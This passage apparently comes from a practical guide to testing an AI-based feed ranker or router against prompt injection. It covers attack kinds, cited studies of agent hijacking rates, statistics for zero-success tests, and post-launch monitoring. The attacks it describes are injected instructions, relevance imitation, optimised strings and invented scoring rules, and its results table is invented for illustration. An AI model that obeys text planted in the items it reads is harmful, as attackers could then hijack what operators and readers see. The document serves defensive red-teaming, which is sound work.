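The first step is to collect honest items from the operator's own stream and have people label them, because results on text from elsewhere can be misleading. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen small detectors, classifiers that look for injected instructions in the text an AI agent receives. One wrongly flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30% of the harmless records that tools returned in the AgentDojo benchmark. Another gave its highest possible score to a record containing only "Password updated."

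Only about 2% of the items in the digest's stream are relevant, so finding 300 relevant ones by random sampling would mean labelling about 15,000 items. It is quicker to take two weeks of items, label everything the model scored above 40, and label a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant items it scored too low. To calculate rates for the whole stream, the operator has to weight each item in that sample by the number of items it represents.

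The set also needs honest items that are hard to judge, such as the post about swimming-pool pumps and practical posts full of commands. A model trained to resist injections may skip parts of the practical posts. The operator then tunes the cut-off and the defences on one half of the set and keeps the other half unused until the final test.

### Attack only what the model gets right

The tester next picks irrelevant items that score below the cut-off and tries to get them through by adding hostile text. An irrelevant item that passes without hostile text is an ordinary error, and counting it would inflate the attack success rate. The tester also has to measure accuracy on clean text before running any attacks, because a model that can't do the task may look resistant, as Gemma 3 1B did in the ranking experiments.

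The items should resemble what an attacker would submit, so boiler advertisements are more useful than football reports. If the software also collects the comments under a post, strangers can add text to someone else's relevant item, so the tester should also try to lower the scores of such items.

An attack succeeds only if the altered item passes and is still irrelevant. An advertisement rewritten until it answers the reader's question has stopped being hostile. Someone has to check this, and a language model that does the checking adds errors of its own:

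Measured rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it counts as successes × (1 − true rate))

If the checker recognises 90% of real successes and counts 10% of failures as successes, a true success rate of 5% is measured as 14%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that such errors can also distort comparisons between systems. In its example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the checker is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the checker makes different kinds of error on each system. When successes are rare, a person can check them all.

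### Cover the kinds of attack and hold one back

The test should include injected instructions, relevance imitation and optimised strings, placed at the start, middle and end of short and long items in every language the stream contains. With four languages, that makes 24 combinations for each kind of attack. If the tester makes 300 attacks of each kind, each combination gets only 12 or 13, too few to assess it. The tester can instead assign the combinations at random and report results separately by position, length and language, which gives about 100 attacks for each position.

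The tester should also try the defences on a kind of attack that nobody used while tuning them, because a defence can do much better on familiar kinds. Liu set the cut-off of the detector PIGuard so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on BIPIA examples, though not on the particular attacks in this test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which researchers train on all their collections of attacks except one and test on that one.

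A held-back kind serves only once. If the operator changes a defence because of the result, the next test needs a new one.

### Give the tester tries and inside knowledge

The tester should know the prompt, the filters and the cut-off, since an adaptive attacker may work them out. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a sensible order for testing. Its attacker first tries existing attacks, then tries wording that doesn't resemble instructions, and finally uses a language model to rewrite the text for ten rounds against the specific defence. One defence, which cleans incoming text, failed noticeably only in the last stage.

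*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, also found a large difference between existing attacks and new ones written for a specific model. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks against that model using some of the tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on the other tasks.

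The number of tries an attacker gets matters as much as what the attacker knows. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents search for injections in 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. When weaker Gemini models attacked, it resisted the first 150 tries in every scenario, so a test report should also name the attacker. The tested models were agents with tools, and the researchers had switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, so the figures don't predict how often a digest would fail.

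### What to report

A test report needs the results without attacks, the success rate and number of tries for each kind of attack, and the share of places taken by hostile items. Readers can't compare success rates without the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, and another succeeded on 31% with one try at each.

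The share of places matters most to the reader of a feed, who sees only the 20 chosen items. As the earlier calculation showed, the same success rate can mean losing anywhere from almost no places to six. Some defences, such as a limit on places per author, don't change the model's verdicts, so their effect appears only in this measure.

To measure how hostile items affect the whole pipeline, the tester can replay 50 recorded nights with 20 hostile items added to each. The tester should select attacks without regard to whether they worked in earlier tests. The report should give results for the worst night as well as the average, since hostile items with the same wording tend to succeed together.

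A router doesn't rank items, so its operator should report attack success by destination. CAISI's agent carried out five malicious tasks 57% of the time on average, but the tasks ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The operator of a customer-service router should report wrong routes to automatic refunds separately.

### What a test without any successes proves

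Suppose the tester makes 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If n attacks all fail and n is large, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

At 1,000 attempts a day, a success rate of 1% would still mean ten successful attacks a day. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would let through five a day and has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 independent attacks, which cost about 32 cents in calls to GPT-6 Luna. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers who face the same problem with drug side effects, also advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked. Passing 3,000 tests is little evidence of safety if the attacks were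 weak.

The harder requirement is independence. In tests on a maths benchmark, Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that a model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula from survey sampling corrects for this:

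Effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per source, and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, with 1 meaning identical. If the tester puts ten wordings into 30 items each, m is 30. With the ρ of 0.74 that Qiu found for maths templates, the 300 tests count as about 13 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 20%. With 0.037, Qiu's figure for programming tasks from the same software project, they count as about 145, and the limit is 2%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test in which no attack succeeds, because every result is the same, but can estimate it from an earlier test of the undefended prompt.

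The scores of failed attacks are also useful. If the best of 300 attacks scored 68 against a cut-off of 70, the operator has more reason to worry than if it scored 30. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict harmful answers from chat models. They measure how likely each of a few hundred requests is to produce one, take the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate to larger numbers of requests. When they forecast misuse from 900 requests to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that live requests resemble the test requests, but adaptive attackers will deliberately send ones that don't.

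### Deciding from a results table

For rates above zero, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, which the free SciPy software calculates. The usual textbook error bar has zero width when there are no successes, and the paper found it too narrow even with 100 tests.

The example below compares a small model using a plain prompt (A) with the same model after training to ignore instructions in the data (B). All the results are invented. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 40 tries worked. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which assume independent tests.

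| Measure | Items | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant items that pass | 300 | 92% (88–95%) | 88% (84–91%) |
| Honest irrelevant items that pass | 1,000 | 2% (1–3%) | 2% (1–3%) |
| Success of injected instructions | 300 | 30% (25–35%) | 0% (0–1.3%) |
| Success of relevance imitation | 300 | 15% (11–19%) | 14% (11–18%) |
| Success of optimised strings | 300 | 8% (5–12%) | 2% (1–4%) |
| Success of invented scoring rules (held back) | 300 | 20% (16–25%) | 18% (14–23%) |
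| Hostile places out of 20, average of 50 nights | | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Hostile places out of 20, worst night | | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the operator decided before the test to launch only if at least 85% of relevant items pass and hostile items take up no more than one place a night on average. Neither version meets both conditions, but B comes close.

The first row shows that B passes fewer relevant items than A. The two ranges overlap, but both versions scored the same 300 items, so the operator can test the difference by comparing them item by item. If B dropped 14 relevant items that A passed and passed 2 that A dropped, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The loss is real but acceptable, because about 35 of the night's 40 relevant items still pass and the digest needs 20.

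B's training does little against text that imitates relevance or invents scoring rules, so more of the same training is unlikely to help. The operator could instead limit how many places go to items that link to the same website, then replay the 50 nights from stored scores without paying for new model calls. The tester should also try to beat the limit by spreading the advertisements over several websites.

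### Signals to watch after launch

The cheapest way to monitor the system is to plant items whose correct verdicts the operator knows. Every night the software scores the same 50 items, half of them relevant and half hostile, and removes them before it builds the digest. The text never changes, so a shift of several points in their scores means that the model, the prompt or the text cleaning has changed, perhaps without the operator's knowledge. The 50 extra calls cost about half a cent. The software must score these items again each night, because stored scores would not reflect a change.

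Sudden clusters of high scores can sometimes reveal a new kind of attack, which planted items can't. With the pass rates assumed earlier, about 75 legitimate items pass on a normal night, give or take 9. An alarm set at 100 passing items would catch a large number of hostile items but not six successful advertisements. A more sensitive check is to count how many of the top 20 items come from new accounts or link to a website that has never appeared before.

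A cluster doesn't prove an attack, since a new heat pump subsidy would also produce one. Around 23 July 2026, X users began posting images that change when the viewer taps and holds them, and these soon filled some people's timelines. According to Roboin's *Annoyed by X’s “tap and hold” images?* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called the posts a "spam attack" and said X had reduced their visibility. Many of the people posting were probably just joining a trend, but the number of posts still made the feed worse.

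Near-duplicate items are stronger evidence. Software can detect them by breaking each item into overlapping five-word sequences, then dividing the number of sequences two items share by the number of distinct sequences across both. A 300-word advertisement has 296 sequences. If a spammer replaces 15 well-separated words, 75 sequences change and 221 stay the same, so the two versions overlap by 221 / 371, or about 60%. Unrelated posts share almost no sequences. But a language model can cheaply rewrite the whole advertisement, so the software should also compare embeddings and links.

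Readers can report bad items that reached them. Competitors can file false reports, so the operator should treat a report as a reason to inspect the item, not as a label for retraining.

A good item that the system buried will go unreported unless its author notices. An appeal button gives the author a way to report it. Search Engine Journal reported that one X user who received a notice marking their account as spam asked for a review and was back about 12 hours later. The operator should also look for buried items directly. A random sample of 100 of the night's rejected items would usually contain none of the four relevant ones, so it is better to check items just below the cut-off and items that a filter altered or blocked.

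### How fast spammers adapted on X

The same Search Engine Journal article collects Bier's posts about spam from late July 2026. One spammer, whose replies recommended a "great trader", had changed method 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Other spammers had begun writing replies with X's own Grok, and Bier said X had blocked that method the day before.

Bier said X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, while such spam "would fester for months at Twitter". If X had kept that pace throughout, the 40 methods would have worked for a total of 20 to 30 days out of about 180, plus the time X took to notice each one. At that speed, a daily digest would lose about one edition to each new method.

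These are the company's own claims, and X hasn't published the share of spam that still gets through, which is needed to test them. X also announced that it had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studies bots, called this "a tiny drop in the ocean" in Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet*, because Twitter used to suspend more accounts than that every week.

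X's other figures are hard to reconcile with this one. Social Media Today's *X eliminates thousands of accounts in new bot purge* reports that in April X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, a pace that would reach 42,000 in under three and a half hours. It also reports that X had removed 1.7 million reply-spam bots the previous October. Also in April, Bier said that no existing technology could fix spam replies to cryptocurrency accounts, according to *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026). The number of removed accounts rises when an operator gets better at catching spam, but also when there is more spam.

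The account of the 40 changes is more useful to other operators because it describes what one determined author did after each block. At that rate, a defence that passed its launch test in January would have faced about seven new methods by February.

### When to test again

The operator should repeat the full test whenever the model, the prompt, the text cleaning or the cut-off changes. A new model version can change the results a great deal. Against Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the first 150 tries in 3% of scenarios, while its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so in 31%. An operator who rents a model should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, to control when the version changes.

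A new version needs testing even if it resists old attacks better than the last one did. CAISI's testers hijacked an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% of the time, although it resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor. Each round of testing should include the hostile items caught since the last round, fresh attacks written against the current version, and a new held-back kind of attack. A monthly round is worthwhile even if the operator changes nothing, because attackers will have changed their text.
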